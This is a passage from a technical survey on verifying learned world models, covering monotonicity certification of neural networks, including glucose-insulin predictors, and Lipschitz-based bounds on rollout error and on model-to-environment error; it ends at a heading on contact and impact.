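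In a deeper network the slope contains products of the z variables. Liu and colleagues consider giving each path through the network its own binary variable, but a network with three hidden layers of 20 neurons would need 8,000, too many for a solver to handle within an hour. LipMIP's encoding would need only 60, one per neuron, because it uses real variables for the partial products.

Liu and colleagues instead divide the network into pairs of layers and check each pair separately. If every pair is monotone, so is the whole network. But a monotone network can still fail this check. For example, if two pairs each negate their input, neither is monotone, but together they compute the identity, which is. Checking single layers would be even stricter, since it would rule out all negative weights.

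Because a trained network may fail the paired check, they train it to pass. They penalize the squared negative slopes of each pair at 1,024 random inputs. If the network still fails the check, they multiply the penalty's coefficient by ten and train again. The plain penalty always left the smallest slope slightly below zero, so they added a small margin. As printed, their formula would tolerate small negative slopes, but this is probably a misprint.

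Checking a pair of layers took less than 4 seconds on a 48-core computer when the first layer had 100 neurons. Liu and colleagues consider an exact solution impractical with around 1,000 integer variables. The table compares their certified networks with two designs that are monotonic by construction. In each dataset, the output must be monotonic in only some of the inputs, such as 4 of 13 in the reoffending data.

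| Prediction task | Certified network | Deep lattice network | Non-negative weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending, accuracy | 68.8% | 67.9% | 67.3% |
| Comments on blog posts, error | 0.158 | 0.161 | 0.168 |
| Loan defaults, accuracy | 65.2% | 65.1% | 65.1% |
| Disease in chest X-rays, accuracy | 66.3% | 65.4% | 64.7% |

The certified networks had 8,492 to 23,112 parameters, compared with 27,903 to 39,949 for the lattices. Most differences in accuracy are small, and the X-ray result depends on retraining the network that extracts features from the images, which wasn't possible with the lattice method. Without that retraining, the certified network's accuracy fell to 62.3%, the lowest of all the methods. Every baseline was also monotone, so the results don't show how much requiring monotonicity reduces accuracy.

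### Correcting the predictions

In *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020) correct a network's predictions without changing the network. For each input x, a solver finds the highest prediction at any input that is no greater than x in the monotone variables and equal to x in the others. This maximum replaces the network's prediction and defines the upper envelope.

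Suppose a model predicts that a room will reach 20, 19 and 21 degrees with 1, 2 and 3 kilowatts of heating. The upper envelope, which takes the maximum prediction over inputs no greater than x, changes these to 20, 20 and 21. It is monotone whatever the network computes, because raising x only adds candidates to the maximum. A lower envelope, which takes the minimum over inputs no less than x, gives 19, 19 and 21.

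The solver must vary all the monotone variables together. If it varied them one at a time, a high prediction at (1, 0) would raise the envelope at (1, 1) but not at (2, 1), so the envelope could fall as the first variable rises.

Sivaraman and colleagues tested the method on four public datasets. The best ordinary network violated monotonicity at 1% to 99% of the test points, depending on the dataset and variables. Correcting the predictions hardly changed their accuracy. On fuel consumption, the mean squared error went from 9.33 to between 9.19 and 9.63, and on house prices it fell slightly.

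The main drawback is speed, since every prediction requires a call to the solver. The call added a few seconds per prediction for a fuel-consumption network with three layers of 12 neurons, and more for larger networks. Finding the worst violation anywhere in the input space took 48 minutes for a single variable. A few seconds may be acceptable for a loan decision, but a planner that needs 1,000 predictions would take 50 minutes at three seconds each.

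Evaluating the envelope once at the box's top corner still covers the whole box, but the solver must find the highest prediction over every permitted state below that corner. This takes at least as much work as maximising the network over the box directly.

The same solver can supply training data. Sivaraman and colleagues added the counterexamples found at each training point to the training set and retrained the network. In regression tasks, they labelled the counterexamples with averaged predictions. Retraining reduced the number of test points with violations by 62% on average. It also lowered the error on fuel consumption from 9.33 to 8.63 with three monotone variables. Some violations usually remained, so a guarantee still required the envelope. Choosing the retrained network with the fewest violations gave a higher error than applying the envelope to the original network.

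### Insulin and blood glucose

Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton (2020), in *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics*, checked neural networks that predict blood glucose. Some designs for an artificial pancreas, which doses insulin automatically for people with type 1 diabetes, use such networks, and getting the sign of insulin's effect on glucose wrong could be fatal. The networks they checked predicted glucose an hour ahead from seven glucose readings and seven insulin doses over the previous half hour.

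The requirement was that more insulin, with everything else unchanged, must never raise the predicted glucose. A network trained on patient data can learn the opposite. People often take insulin just before a meal, and the meal then raises their glucose. If the network has no data on meals, it may attribute the rise to the insulin.

Kushner and colleagues connected two copies of each network and gave them the same inputs, except that one copy received up to 0.1 units more insulin in one dose. They then used mixed-integer programming to maximise the difference between the two predictions. This method doesn't use derivatives, so kinks are not a problem. Small steps are enough because a larger increase is a series of small ones. They repeated the check for each of the seven doses, with limits on the glucose readings and on how fast they could change.

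Both networks trained without a constraint violated the monotonicity requirement. One was an ordinary network with two layers of eight neurons, and the other processed glucose and insulin separately in its first layer. A third network satisfied the requirement. It had the same separated structure, but the signs of its weights forced insulin to lower the prediction. Measuring accuracy did not reveal the violations.

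| Network | Typical error (mg/dL) | Predictions within 20% | More insulin never raises glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46 | 63% | No |
| Separated inputs | 47 | 62% | No |
| Separated inputs, fixed signs | 46 | 61% | Yes |

Enforcing the sign therefore cost almost nothing here, although the study compared only one network of each kind.

The solver's first counterexamples used glucose patterns that patients rarely have, so Kushner and colleagues repeated the check with 10,800 recorded patterns and found violations nearly as large. In one case, a patient's glucose had fallen to a dangerously low 43 mg/dL. Increasing an earlier insulin dose from 0.21 to 0.31 units raised the network's predicted glucose from 181 to 208 mg/dL. A controller that relied on this network might give insulin to a patient who urgently needed sugar.

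Newer verifiers also compare two copies of a network. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bounds the difference between corresponding neurons in the two copies and splits the problem by whether a difference is positive or negative. On 817 problems about whether similar inputs give similar outputs, this method was faster and solved more problems than splitting by whether individual neurons are active.

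They did not test monotonicity, and g shows why the advantage may not carry over. Raising the input of g raises the inputs of all four neurons, so the signs of these changes are already known and there is nothing left to split on. The bounds still allow the second and fourth neurons to change while the others don't. A proof requires knowing which neurons are on, and splitting the input at −1, 0, 9 and 10 provides that information.

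### Why a penalty is not a proof

A penalty measures slopes only at sampled inputs. Suppose a network slopes the wrong way in a region that covers a tenth of the range of each input. With six inputs, the region fills a millionth of the input volume, and 1,024 random points will miss it 99.9% of the time. Training for 10,000 steps, with 1,024 new points at each step, would hit it about ten times. With fourteen inputs, the expected number of hits over the same training is about one ten-millionth.

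Sartor and colleagues point out that penalties that use the training data enforce monotonicity only on inputs similar to those data points, but a planner may try actions that nobody has recorded.

Varying one input at a time from a few chosen states can also miss violations. Liu and colleagues give an example of a network trained with a penalty. Its prediction rose with each of four inputs when they varied that input alone from one person's record, but changing several inputs together revealed a violation. Non-negative slopes everywhere would have ruled this out, but the four tests covered only four lines through one point.

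Ibrahim, Banjar and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting accuracy is not enough*, trained LSTMs to predict glucose for individual patients in two groups. During training, they increased the model's input for active insulin by half and penalised any resulting rise in the next predicted glucose value. They then tested five insulin doses at ten moments in each patient's record and scored how consistently a larger dose lowered the glucose predicted for two hours later, with 1 as a perfect score.

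Adding the penalty to an otherwise identical model raised the score from 0.71 to 0.95 in one group and from 0.74 to 1.00 in the other. Even the score of 1.00 doesn't certify monotonicity, because it covers only five doses and averages the response over the ten moments, which can hide a wrong response at one of them. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty of this kind doesn't guarantee monotonicity everywhere.

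The penalty also increased prediction error. Five minutes ahead, the error rose only from 6.6 to 6.9 mg/dL in the first group and from 5.9 to 6.3 in the second, but two hours ahead, it rose from 64 to 75 and from 68 to 88.

### Checking or building in

A network that is monotone by construction needs no check, however large it is. Liu and colleagues timed their check on layers of about 100 neurons, while Alavi and colleagues certified a system with 13,659 state variables. Alavi and colleagues used Max-Monotone Networks as certificates, which are monotone by construction and can approximate any monotone function.

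A check also applies only to the weights the verifier examined, so engineers must repeat it if they update the model with new data. Tan makes a similar point about dropout, which estimates uncertainty by switching off random neurons and comparing the resulting predictions. Each selection of neurons is a different network, and a proof for the full network doesn't cover the others. In Tan's tests, networks trained with a monotonicity penalty violated monotonicity, while the design with monotonicity built in had no violations, with or without dropout.

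Faults in the stored weights raise the same problem. Wurm proves that if the weights may vary, even within very small ranges, verification is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This holds even for networks without ReLU. Sartor and colleagues designed a layer that is monotone for any weights, so it would stay monotone even if a corrupted weight ruined its accuracy.

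Checking is flexible because it works on existing networks and doesn't exclude accurate functions that a particular monotone architecture represents poorly. This flexibility mattered more in 2020, when Liu and colleagues compared their method with lattices and non-negative weights, than it does now that less restrictive designs are available. For a new world model whose signs are known from physics, building them into the architecture is usually better. Checking is most useful for a model that someone else has trained. A failed check can also be useful, because the counterexample shows which inputs produce the wrong response.

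## How errors grow over many predicted steps

To predict more than one step ahead, a planner feeds the model's prediction back in as the next input. Such a rollout can drift away from the real system even if every step is accurate, because each new prediction starts from a state that is already slightly wrong. A Lipschitz bound limits how far the rollout can drift.

### Two ways to split the error

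Start the model and the real system in the same state and give them the same actions. After some number of steps, the real state is x and the predicted state is x̂. Leaving the action out of the notation, the error one step later is f(x̂) − F(x). Adding and subtracting f(x) gives

f(x̂) − F(x) = [f(x̂) − f(x)] + [f(x) − F(x)].

The first bracket is at most L_f times the present error, because it compares the model's predictions from two states. The second is the one-step error at the real state x. If that is at most ε, then each step multiplies the existing error by at most L_f and adds at most ε. The bound is ε after one step, ε(1 + L_f) after two, and after H steps

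error ≤ ε(1 + L_f + L_f² + … + L_f^(H−1)).

Adding and subtracting F(x̂) instead gives

f(x̂) − F(x) = [f(x̂) − F(x̂)] + [F(x̂) − F(x)],

which leads to the same formula with L_F in place of L_f. But ε must now limit the one-step error at the predicted states.

The version with L_F is hard to use because L_F is unknown and a rollout may reach states that the real system never visits, where there are no recordings to compare with the model. The version with L_f needs the one-step error only at states the real system passes through, and an engineer can certify L_f from the weights. A certificate of f is therefore useful beyond a single prediction, although ε still has to come from data and assumptions about F. The actions are the same in both runs, so L_f can be the smaller constant that holds when only the state varies.

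The table gives the bound for a one-step error of 0.01.

| L | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.065 | 0.088 | 0.099 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 0.57 | 11.6 |
| 2.2 | 22 | 59,000 | 10^15 |

When L is below 1, the error bound levels off at ε/(1 − L), where ε is the one-step error. When L is above 1, the bound grows exponentially with the number of steps, and so does the effect of overestimating L. For a one-step error of 0.01, if the true constant is 1.1 but the best certificate is 2.2, the bound after 50 steps is about 10^15 instead of 11.6. Even with Younger's fairly strict caps of 1.2 and 1.5, the same one-step error could grow to 1.9 or 66, respectively, over a 20-step plan.

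Local Lipschitz constants can tighten the error bound. If the error so far is at most r, the real state lies within r of the predicted one, so the next step only needs a Lipschitz bound that holds over the ball of radius r around the predicted state, such as one from ECLipsE-Gen-Local. Once r is large, the ball is large too and the advantage disappears.

### The bound in reinforcement learning

Asadi and colleagues introduced this bound to reinforcement learning, where a controller learns from rewards. Their version also covers random systems, and they say it generalises a slightly looser bound that Venkatraman and others published in 2015 for deterministic models.

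A model of a random system predicts a probability distribution, so its error is a distance between distributions. Asadi and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose the real system adds or subtracts 1 at random and the model adds or subtracts 1.1. The Wasserstein distance is 0.1. Total variation, another common measure, is at its maximum of 1 because the two sets of outcomes don't overlap. It would still be 1 if the model added or subtracted 100.

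Their theorem uses the smaller of L_f and L_F, which is possible because it assumes that the one-step error is at most ε at every state, so both ways of splitting the error are available. They also show that the formula can't be improved without further assumptions, since the error after H steps equals the bound when F(x) = Lx and f(x) = Lx + ε.

A second theorem bounds the error in the predicted total reward when later rewards count for less. If each step's reward is worth γ times the previous one's, and the reward changes by at most K per unit of state, the error is at most

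γKε / ((1 − γ)(1 − γL)),

provided γL is below 1. For γ = 0.95, K = 1 and ε = 0.01, this is 1.3 for L = 0.9, 3.8 for L = 1 and 76 for L = 1.05. Above about 1.053 there is no finite bound. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) contrasts the result with older bounds, known as simulation lemmas, that grow with the square of the planning horizon. The improvement requires L to be below 1. At L = 1, the formula also grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ), which plays the part of the horizon.

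If a policy chooses each action from the current state, an error in the state also changes the actions, so the relevant Lipschitz constant is that of the model and policy combined. For example, if f(x, u) = 1.1x + u and the policy is u = −0.3x, the combination is 0.8x, which contracts even though the model alone doesn't. Bounding the two separately gives 1.1 + 0.3 = 1.4, which doesn't show the contraction. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) derives a reward bound for this case that multiplies a formula like the one above by a factor that grows with the policy's Lipschitz constants.

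Predicting many steps in a single evaluation avoids the recursion. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) takes this approach. So do Song, Wang and Li (2026) in *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization*, where the network takes the current latent state and a sequence of actions and outputs all the future latent states at once. They cite the rollout bound with L_f as motivation but do not compute L_f. With this approach, however, a one-step ε is no longer enough for a safety argument, which needs a limit on the error of the whole prediction for every sequence of actions the planner might try.

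### The choice of norm

A model can look explosive in one norm and contract in another. Take the linear model x' = Ax with

```
A = [ 0.9   10  ]
    [ 0     0.9 ]
```

Both eigenvalues of A are 0.9, so any error eventually decays to zero. But an error of 1 in the second variable causes an error of 10 in the first after one step, and that error peaks at about 39 after nine or ten steps. The Euclidean norm of A is about 10.1, so for ε = 0.01 the rollout bound after 50 steps is about 10^47.

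Measuring the first variable in a unit 100 times as large changes the entry 10 to 0.1 and lowers the norm to 0.951. The error bound then never exceeds 0.01/(1 − 0.951), or about 0.21, however long the rollout. In the original units, this bound is about 21. The true worst case is about 10, which occurs if the model is always wrong by 0.01 in the second variable, so the bound is only about twice as large as it needs to be. A unit 1,000 times as large as the original gives a smaller norm, 0.905, but a worse bound of about 105 in the original units.

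A norm of this kind exists for every matrix whose eigenvalues are all smaller than 1 in absolute value. Finding one for a neural network is harder, because the network's Jacobian differs from state to state and the same norm has to work for all of them.

### Growth measured in trained models

Several studies from 2026 use the rollout bound to motivate their methods, but most measure growth at sampled states or only encourage smoothness. *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry* rolls out pairs of latent states for 20 steps and divides the final distance by the initial one. It reports the 95th percentile of this ratio over 240 random pairs and states that this is not a certificate. On Moving-MNIST, a set of videos of drifting digits, a training term that rewards consistent multi-step predictions lowered the ratio from 4.96 to 1.01. A ratio of 4.96 corresponds to growth of only about 8% per step.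 The 20-step prediction error roughly halved, from 0.365 to 0.177.

The error doesn't seem to have depended on getting the ratio below 1. A weaker version of the training term gave the same error of 0.177 with a ratio of 1.04. In the tasks with actions, the ratio fell from 2.51 to 1.74 on a pendulum and didn't fall on a cart-pole. On the pendulum, planning worked best with the model trained without the term, even though that model had the highest ratio.

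Sonigra and Kumar (2026), in *Dreaming Smoothly and Sample Efficiently with Gradient Penalized Latent Dynamics*, penalise large slopes at sampled states in DreamerV3, a widely used latent world model. They argue that a global Lipschitz constant can be too restrictive because it may come from inputs that never occur. On a set of simulated control tasks, the penalty raised the average normalised score by 17.7% after a million steps. The penalty applies to the map that infers the latent state from observations, and it gives no bound on how errors grow in a rollout.

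A growth factor computed from the weights can greatly overestimate how fast errors grow. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) studies models whose state is a graph. Its growth factor multiplies the norms of the weight matrices by the spectral radius of the graph's adjacency matrix, which is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. For graphs with 50 nodes, the factor ranged from 8.7 for a chain to 225 for a fully connected graph. Over 32 steps, a factor of 8.7 allows an error 10^29 times the one-step error. The median squared errors barely grew, reaching between 0.00017 and 0.0005 after 32 steps, and the fully connected graph had the smallest. The only rollouts that diverged were on graphs with factors between 16 and 24.

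Part of the looseness is avoidable, because the paper's example network uses a normalised adjacency matrix. The norm of this matrix is at most 1, so the weights alone give a valid factor, which would lower 225 to about 4.6. For directed graphs, the factor can also be too small, for the same reason that the eigenvalues of A above don't limit its short-term growth. A directed graph without cycles has a spectral radius of 0, yet errors still pass along its edges.

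Song and Cai also consider models that predict the connections as well as the nodes, and track the two errors separately. Suppose each error alone would shrink to 0.9 of its size per step, but 0.2 of each is also added to the other. Their sum then grows by a factor of 1.1 per step.

### Chaotic systems

In a chaotic system, nearby states separate exponentially on average, though the state stays within a limited range. The average rate is the Lyapunov exponent λ, so a small distance grows by a factor of about e^λ per unit of time, and no valid error bound can stay small for long. An error of size ε reaches a tolerance δ after roughly ln(δ/ε)/λ time units. For the Lorenz system, a simplified model of convection with λ ≈ 0.906, making the learned model ten times as accurate extends the forecast by only about 2.5 time units.

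Forcing the model to contract still leaves rollout error, because capping its Lipschitz constant below L_F makes some one-step error unavoidable. With a cap of 0.9, the bound on rollout error levels off at ten times that one-step error.

Wang (2026), in *Certified World Models*, proves how long a small perturbation of the model's state stays small. The theorem lets the norm vary from state to state. A matrix P(z) defines the length of a small change at the state z, and Λ is a number such that no step stretches any small change by more than Λ in this measure. If κ is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue of P anywhere in the region to the smallest, then after T steps the perturbation has grown by at most √κ·Λ^T in ordinary length. It therefore stays below δ for

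(ln(δ/ε) − ½ ln κ) / ln Λ

steps, rounded down. For ε = 0.001, δ = 1 and Λ = 1.1, this is 72 steps if κ = 1 and 24 if κ = 10,000. The rescaling of A above has κ = 10,000, and √κ is its conversion factor of 100.

The theorem concerns only the model and covers a single initial perturbation in a linear approximation. If the region is convex and the model never leaves it, the straight-line argument for Jacobians extends the result to perturbations of any size within the region. Treating the error added at each step as a new perturbation then gives the rollout bound with Λ in place of L_f and an extra factor of √κ. To prove that Λ is valid everywhere, Wang checks it on a grid of states and adds a margin for how fast the Jacobian can change between them.

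The certificate was tightest on the cat map, which stretches a square by a factor of 2.618 per step and wraps it back onto itself. It gave the exact exponent for the map itself, which is the easiest case because the Jacobian is the same everywhere. For networks trained to imitate the map, the certified exponent was 1.17 to 1.26 times the true one, so the proved horizon was about 15% to 20% too short. On the Hénon map, the certified exponent was about three times the true one. On the Lorenz system and the 40-variable Lorenz-96 system, the margin between grid points was so large that the certificate was useless. Wang used a statistical estimate instead, which sometimes exceeded the true horizon.

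Wang's results for public world models are estimates of this kind, which the paper calls candidates, based on the growth rate measured along the model's own rollouts. Wang applied the method to 84 versions of TD-MPC2, a latent world model for simulated robots, each running with its own policy. Half of them showed no reliable exponential growth, so the method gave no horizon. For the other 42, the measured horizon was within a factor of 1.5 of the estimate in only 11 cases, and it was usually shorter than estimated.

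The main reason is that a growth rate leaves out the size of the initial error, so a small L is of little use if ε is too large. For V-JEPA 2-AC, a large video-based model from Meta, the estimated horizon was about nine steps, but on recordings of a real robot its typical relative error after one step was 0.63, already more than three times the tolerance of 0.2.

A network can predict single steps well and still get the rate of error growth wrong. On Lorenz-96, an ordinary network predicted single steps almost perfectly but overestimated the leading Lyapunov exponent by a factor of about 3.4. A network with the system's symmetry built in recovered nearly all 40 exponents.

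Some quantities stay predictable even in a chaotic system. If the real system conserves energy and the model changes it by at most η per step, the error in the predicted energy after H steps is at most Hη. Wang proves this for any conserved quantity, whatever the Lyapunov exponent.

### Upper and lower rollouts

If f is state monotone, two rollouts bound the model's trajectory from every starting state in a box, without a growth factor. For any starting state between a and b, the rollout from a stays below the model's trajectory at every step, and the rollout from b stays above it. If f is also monotone in the action, the lower rollout can use the lowest permitted actions and the upper one the highest, so the bounds cover every sequence of actions in between.

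No narrower bracket would contain all of the model's predictions, because both edges are predictions. If the model's true growth is a factor of 1.1 per step, the bracket widens by that factor, even if the best certified Lipschitz bound is 2.2. In the heated room example, with 2 kilowatts of heating and a starting temperature between 18 and 22 degrees, the two rollouts are at 10.04 and 10.06 degrees after 50 steps.

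Adding ε to every variable at each step of the upper rollout, and subtracting it in the lower one, extends the bracket to the real system. If the real state x is below the upper rollout p, and the model's one-step error at x is at most ε in each variable, then

F(x) ≤ f(x) + ε ≤ f(p) + ε.

The real state is therefore still below the upper rollout one step later. As in the bound with L_f, the one-step error matters only at real states, and F doesn't have to be monotone. With ε = 0.01, the range for the room after 50 steps widens to between 9.94 and 10.16 degrees.

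The matrix A above has no negative entries, so its model is monotone too. With ε = 0.01, each padded rollout stays within 10.1 of the unpadded one in the first variable and within 0.1 in the second. These limits are close to the true worst case. The Euclidean rollout bound was 10^47, and the rescaled one was 21. The bracket requires no choice of norm because it keeps a separate limit for each variable.

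## From the learned model to the real environment

The rollout bounds require a limit ε on the one-step error at every state the real system passes through. Recordings give the error only at the recorded states, and a proof about the learned model f does not limit how the real environment F behaves between them. The engineer must therefore also make an assumption about F. Here, x stands for the state and action together.

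### Why data alone are not enough

Suppose the recordings are exact. Pick any input p that isn't among them, and choose a width w smaller than the distance from p to the nearest recorded input. Then add a spike of height h to F:

s(x) = h · max(0, 1 − ‖x − p‖/w).

The spike is zero at every recorded input, so F + s agrees with all the data. Its sides have slope h/w, which is 1,000 for a height of 1 and a width of 0.001. At a fixed height, the slope grows without limit as the spike narrows. For any finite data set and any number L, some environment therefore fits every observation and has a Lipschitz constant above L. Requiring F to be smooth doesn't help, because the spike could have rounded edges. More recordings leave less room for the spike, but they can't rule it out.

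Data give a lower bound on L_F. If two recorded inputs are 0.1 apart and the next states are 0.3 apart, L_F is at least 3. According to *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026), statistical estimates can also provide only a lower confidence bound unless the samples include every input. Milanese and Novara (2004) point out in *Set Membership identification of nonlinear systems* that without an assumption about F, the model's possible error is unbounded even with exact measurements, whatever algorithm fits the model.

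The lower bound from two recordings, together with a certificate, can still prove that a model is wrong, though more recordings would never be enough to rule out errors everywhere. If L_f were certified to be at most 2, the model would have an error of at least 0.05 at one of the two inputs above, just as it would with a cap that is too tight.

### Assuming a Lipschitz constant for F

Now assume a value for L_F. Let xᵢ be the recorded input nearest to x, at distance d. Going from f(x) to f(xᵢ) changes the value by at most L_f·d, going from f(xᵢ) to F(xᵢ) adds the recorded error, and going from F(xᵢ) to F(x) changes the value by at most L_F·d. Therefore

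|f(x) − F(x)| ≤ |f(xᵢ) − F(xᵢ)| + (L_f + L_F)·d.

If the recorded error is 0.01, L_f = 1.5, L_F = 2 and d = 0.02, the error is at most 0.01 + (1.5 + 2) × 0.02 = 0.08. Engineers can measure the recorded error and d, and they can certify L_f, but they must assume a value for L_F.

The same assumption also bounds the error of a prediction made without the model. F(x) lies within 2 × 0.02 = 0.04 of the recorded value F(xᵢ), so using the nearest recorded value as the prediction has an error bound half as large as the model's. The bound for f is looser because it covers the case where f and F change in opposite directions, which rarely happens with a well-trained model.

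Milanese and Novara get more from the assumption by using every recording. Let yᵢ be the measured next state for input xᵢ, accurate to within η, and let L be the assumed bound on L_F. For a system with one output,

maxᵢ (yᵢ − η − L‖x − xᵢ‖) ≤ F(x) ≤ minᵢ (yᵢ + η + L‖x − xᵢ‖).

This approach is called set membership because it keeps the set of all functions consistent with the data and the assumptions. Milanese and Novara prove that the range for F(x) cannot be narrowed without further information. Suppose exact measurements give F(0) = 0 and F(1) = 1, and L is 2. At x = 0.5, the first measurement allows values from −1 to 1 and the second allows values from 0 to 2, so F(0.5) is between 0 and 1. A model that predicts 0.6 is wrong by at most 0.6, while one that predicts 1.2 is wrong by at least 0.2.

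Overestimating L widens the range and can also worsen the prediction. *NSM Converges to a k-NN Regressor Under Loose Lipschitz Estimates* (Maddalena and Jones, 2020) shows this for the midpoint of the range, which is the prediction with the smallest guaranteed error. As L grows, the midpoint approaches the value at the nearest recording and no longer follows the trend between recordings.

Data can show that an assumed Lipschitz constant L is too small. Suppose two inputs are 0.1 apart, their measured outputs differ by 0.5, and each measurement is accurate to within 0.05. The true outputs then differ by at least 0.4, so L must be at least 4. If each measurement could be off by 0.15, an L of 2 would be enough, so the data alone don't show how much of the difference is slope and how much is noise. Milanese and Novara call an assumption validated if it is consistent with the data, but point out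 that later data may still contradict it.

### Estimating how fast the error changes

The Lipschitz constant of the error f − F is at most L_f + L_F, and it can be much smaller if the model follows the real system closely. Knuth and colleagues estimate it directly. If L_e is this constant, e the largest error on the training data and b the greatest distance from any input in a region to the nearest training input, then the error in the region is at most

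ε = e + L_e·b.

In their one-variable illustration, e is 0.116, L_e is 0.192 and b is 0.363, so ε is 0.186.

To estimate L_e, they fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the largest sampled slopes, as described earlier. They use the estimate only if a goodness-of-fit test at the 5% level doesn't reject the fit. The method requires independent samples and a deterministic real system. Passing the test doesn't prove the distribution correct, because a spike between the samples would affect neither the fit nor the test.

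Each estimate is meant to exceed the true constant with probability 0.975. The method needs three estimates, one for the error and two for parts of the learned model, so the overall confidence is 0.975³, or about 93%. Knuth and colleagues also estimated the model's two constants from samples, because LipSDP couldn't handle their networks, some of which had 4,000 hidden neurons. Certifying those two would raise the overall confidence to 97.5%, but the error's constant would still be an estimate.

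Their planner stays in a trusted region made up of balls around the training data. At each step, the controller chooses the action that, according to the model, returns the robot to its planned path. The real robot then lands within ε of the path every time, so errors don't accumulate as they do in a rollout. This requires at least as many controls as state variables. An arm with seven velocity commands and seven joint angles qualifies, but an arm driven by torques doesn't, because its state also includes the joint speeds.

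Knuth and colleagues tested the method in simulation against a planner that used the same kind of learned model but ignored the trusted region. The table gives the largest distance from the planned path in any run.

| System | Runs | Bound ε | Trusted region | Ordinary planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-variable example | 70 | 0.215 | 0.199 | 15.2 |
| Quadrotor | 100 | 0.134 | 0.008 | 153 |
| Robot arm | 25 | 0.111 | 0.038 | 1.27 |

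The bound held in every run. The feedback was essential in the two-variable example, where the robot strayed by up to 20.9 without it. In separate tests with obstacles, none of the 500 quadrotor plans or 20 arm plans led to a collision. One arm plan had an error of 0.107, within 0.004 of the bound. The collision check for the arm tested only random positions near the path, so it could have missed an obstacle.

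### How many samples an estimate needs

Huang, Roberts and Calliess (2023), in *On the Sample Complexity of Lipschitz Constant Estimation*, derive lower limits on the number of samples that any estimator of a Lipschitz constant needs. Huang (2023), in *On the Theory of Lipschitz Continuous Machine Learning*, gives the constants. Suppose the inputs form a d-dimensional cube with side M, and no second partial derivative exceeds K in size. To estimate the Euclidean Lipschitz constant to within ε for every such function, any method needs at least

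(MK / 20ε)^d

exact observations. An estimate ten times as accurate therefore raises this minimum by a factor of a million for six inputs and 10^14 for fourteen. The robot arm above has fourteen inputs, and for the runs in the table Knuth and colleagues estimated L_e from 275 samples. Their estimate may still be good, because the error of a well-trained model may be a simple function, but this worst-case theory can't confirm it.

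Noise increases the number of samples required. With Gaussian noise and randomly chosen inputs, that number grows at least as fast as 1/ε^(d+4). For six input dimensions (d = 6), halving ε then requires more than 1,000 times as many samples, compared with 64 times as many without noise.

Huang and colleagues also propose an estimator that achieves the best possible rate in both settings. It divides the input space into cells, fits a linear regression in each, and uses the steepest slope as the estimate. Its computation time grows linearly with the number of samples, whereas the time needed to compare every pair of samples grows quadratically.

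All these results depend on K, which limits how fast the slope can change. Without such a limit, a spike could again lie between the samples. Estimating L_F from data therefore replaces an assumption about the slope of F with one about its curvature. The curvature assumption may be easier to justify for some systems, but not for those with sudden impacts.

### Assuming that F is monotone

One pair of exact observations at ordered inputs can show that F is not monotone, just as one pair of predictions can for f. If each measurement can be off by up to η, the measured output must fall by more than 2η to show this. No finite number of observations can prove that F is monotone, because a steep enough spike between the observed points would make F fall on one side without changing any recorded value.

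In high dimensions, most pairs of recorded states can't test monotonicity, because the test requires one state to be at least as large as the other in every variable. Two random states with n independent variables are ordered in this way with probability 2^(1−n), which is 1 in 32 for six variables and 1 in 8,192 for fourteen. A thousand recordings contain 499,500 pairs, but with fourteen variables only about 61 of them would be ordered.

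A finite data set can prove monotonicity if the engineer assumes more about the form of F. Sivaranjani and colleagues describe methods, mainly for linear systems, that check a property for every system consistent with the data. Suppose an unheated room at temperature T has temperature T' = aT an hour later, for some unknown a. The room starts at exactly 20 degrees, and after an hour a thermometer accurate to within half a degree reads 18. Then a is between 0.875 and 0.925, and the room is monotone for every value in that range. One recording is enough here because F is assumed to be linear, and a linear function can't have spikes.

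If the engineer assumes monotonicity instead, the recordings bound F without a Lipschitz constant. F(x) is at least as high as every value recorded below x and at most as high as every value recorded above x. If the recordings show the room cooling from 18 degrees to 16.2 and from 22 to 19.8, then from any starting temperature between 18 and 22 it must end up between 16.2 and 19.8. Assuming a Lipschitz constant too can narrow this range. From 18.5 degrees, a constant of 2 gives an upper limit of 16.2 + 2 × 0.5 = 17.2, so the range shrinks to between 16.2 and 17.2.

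Randomly chosen recordings may give a wide bracket or none, since with fourteen variables only about 1 in 16,384 recordings lies below the centre of the region in every coordinate. But if engineers can choose the experiments, they can run the real system from the bottom and top corners of a box, and those two runs bracket F throughout the box. For harms that only get worse as the variables rise, one safe run from the top corner shows that the whole box is safe.

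A monotonicity certificate for f helps to bound the model's error. If both f and F are monotone on the box from a to b, then at every x in the box

F(a) − f(b) ≤ F(x) − f(x) ≤ F(b) − f(a).

In the room example, a model that is exact at both corners of the box is wrong by at most 3.6 degrees between them, and this limit shrinks as the box gets smaller.

### When physics or design supports the assumption

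For some systems, known equations supply the limits that data can't. If the state's rate of change has Lipschitz constant ℓ in the state, then for a fixed action, the state after a time step Δt has Lipschitz constant at most e^(ℓΔt) in the starting state. For ℓ = 2 per second and a step of 0.1 seconds, this is about 1.22.

A speed limit bounds the height of any spike, so it bounds the error even when L_F is unknown. It does not bound L_F itself. If a room's temperature changes by at most 2 degrees in an hour, two almost identical starting temperatures could still lead to temperatures nearly 4 degrees apart an hour later.

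Physics can also determine the signs, as it does for heat flow between rooms. Such arguments cover only the effects in the equations, and they can fail because of variables the model leaves out.

A system's design can determine whether it is monotone and Lipschitz. Suppose the next temperature is 0.9T + 0.5u, as before, but a thermostat inside the environment runs a 6-kilowatt heater whenever the room is below 20 degrees. A room at 19.9 degrees warms to 20.9, while one at 20.1 cools to 18.1. The real system is neither monotone nor Lipschitz, although the physics of the walls hasn't changed. A heater whose power falls gradually as the room warms, by no more than 1.8 kilowatts per degree, would keep the system monotone with a Lipschitz constant of at most 0.9.

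### Contact and impact

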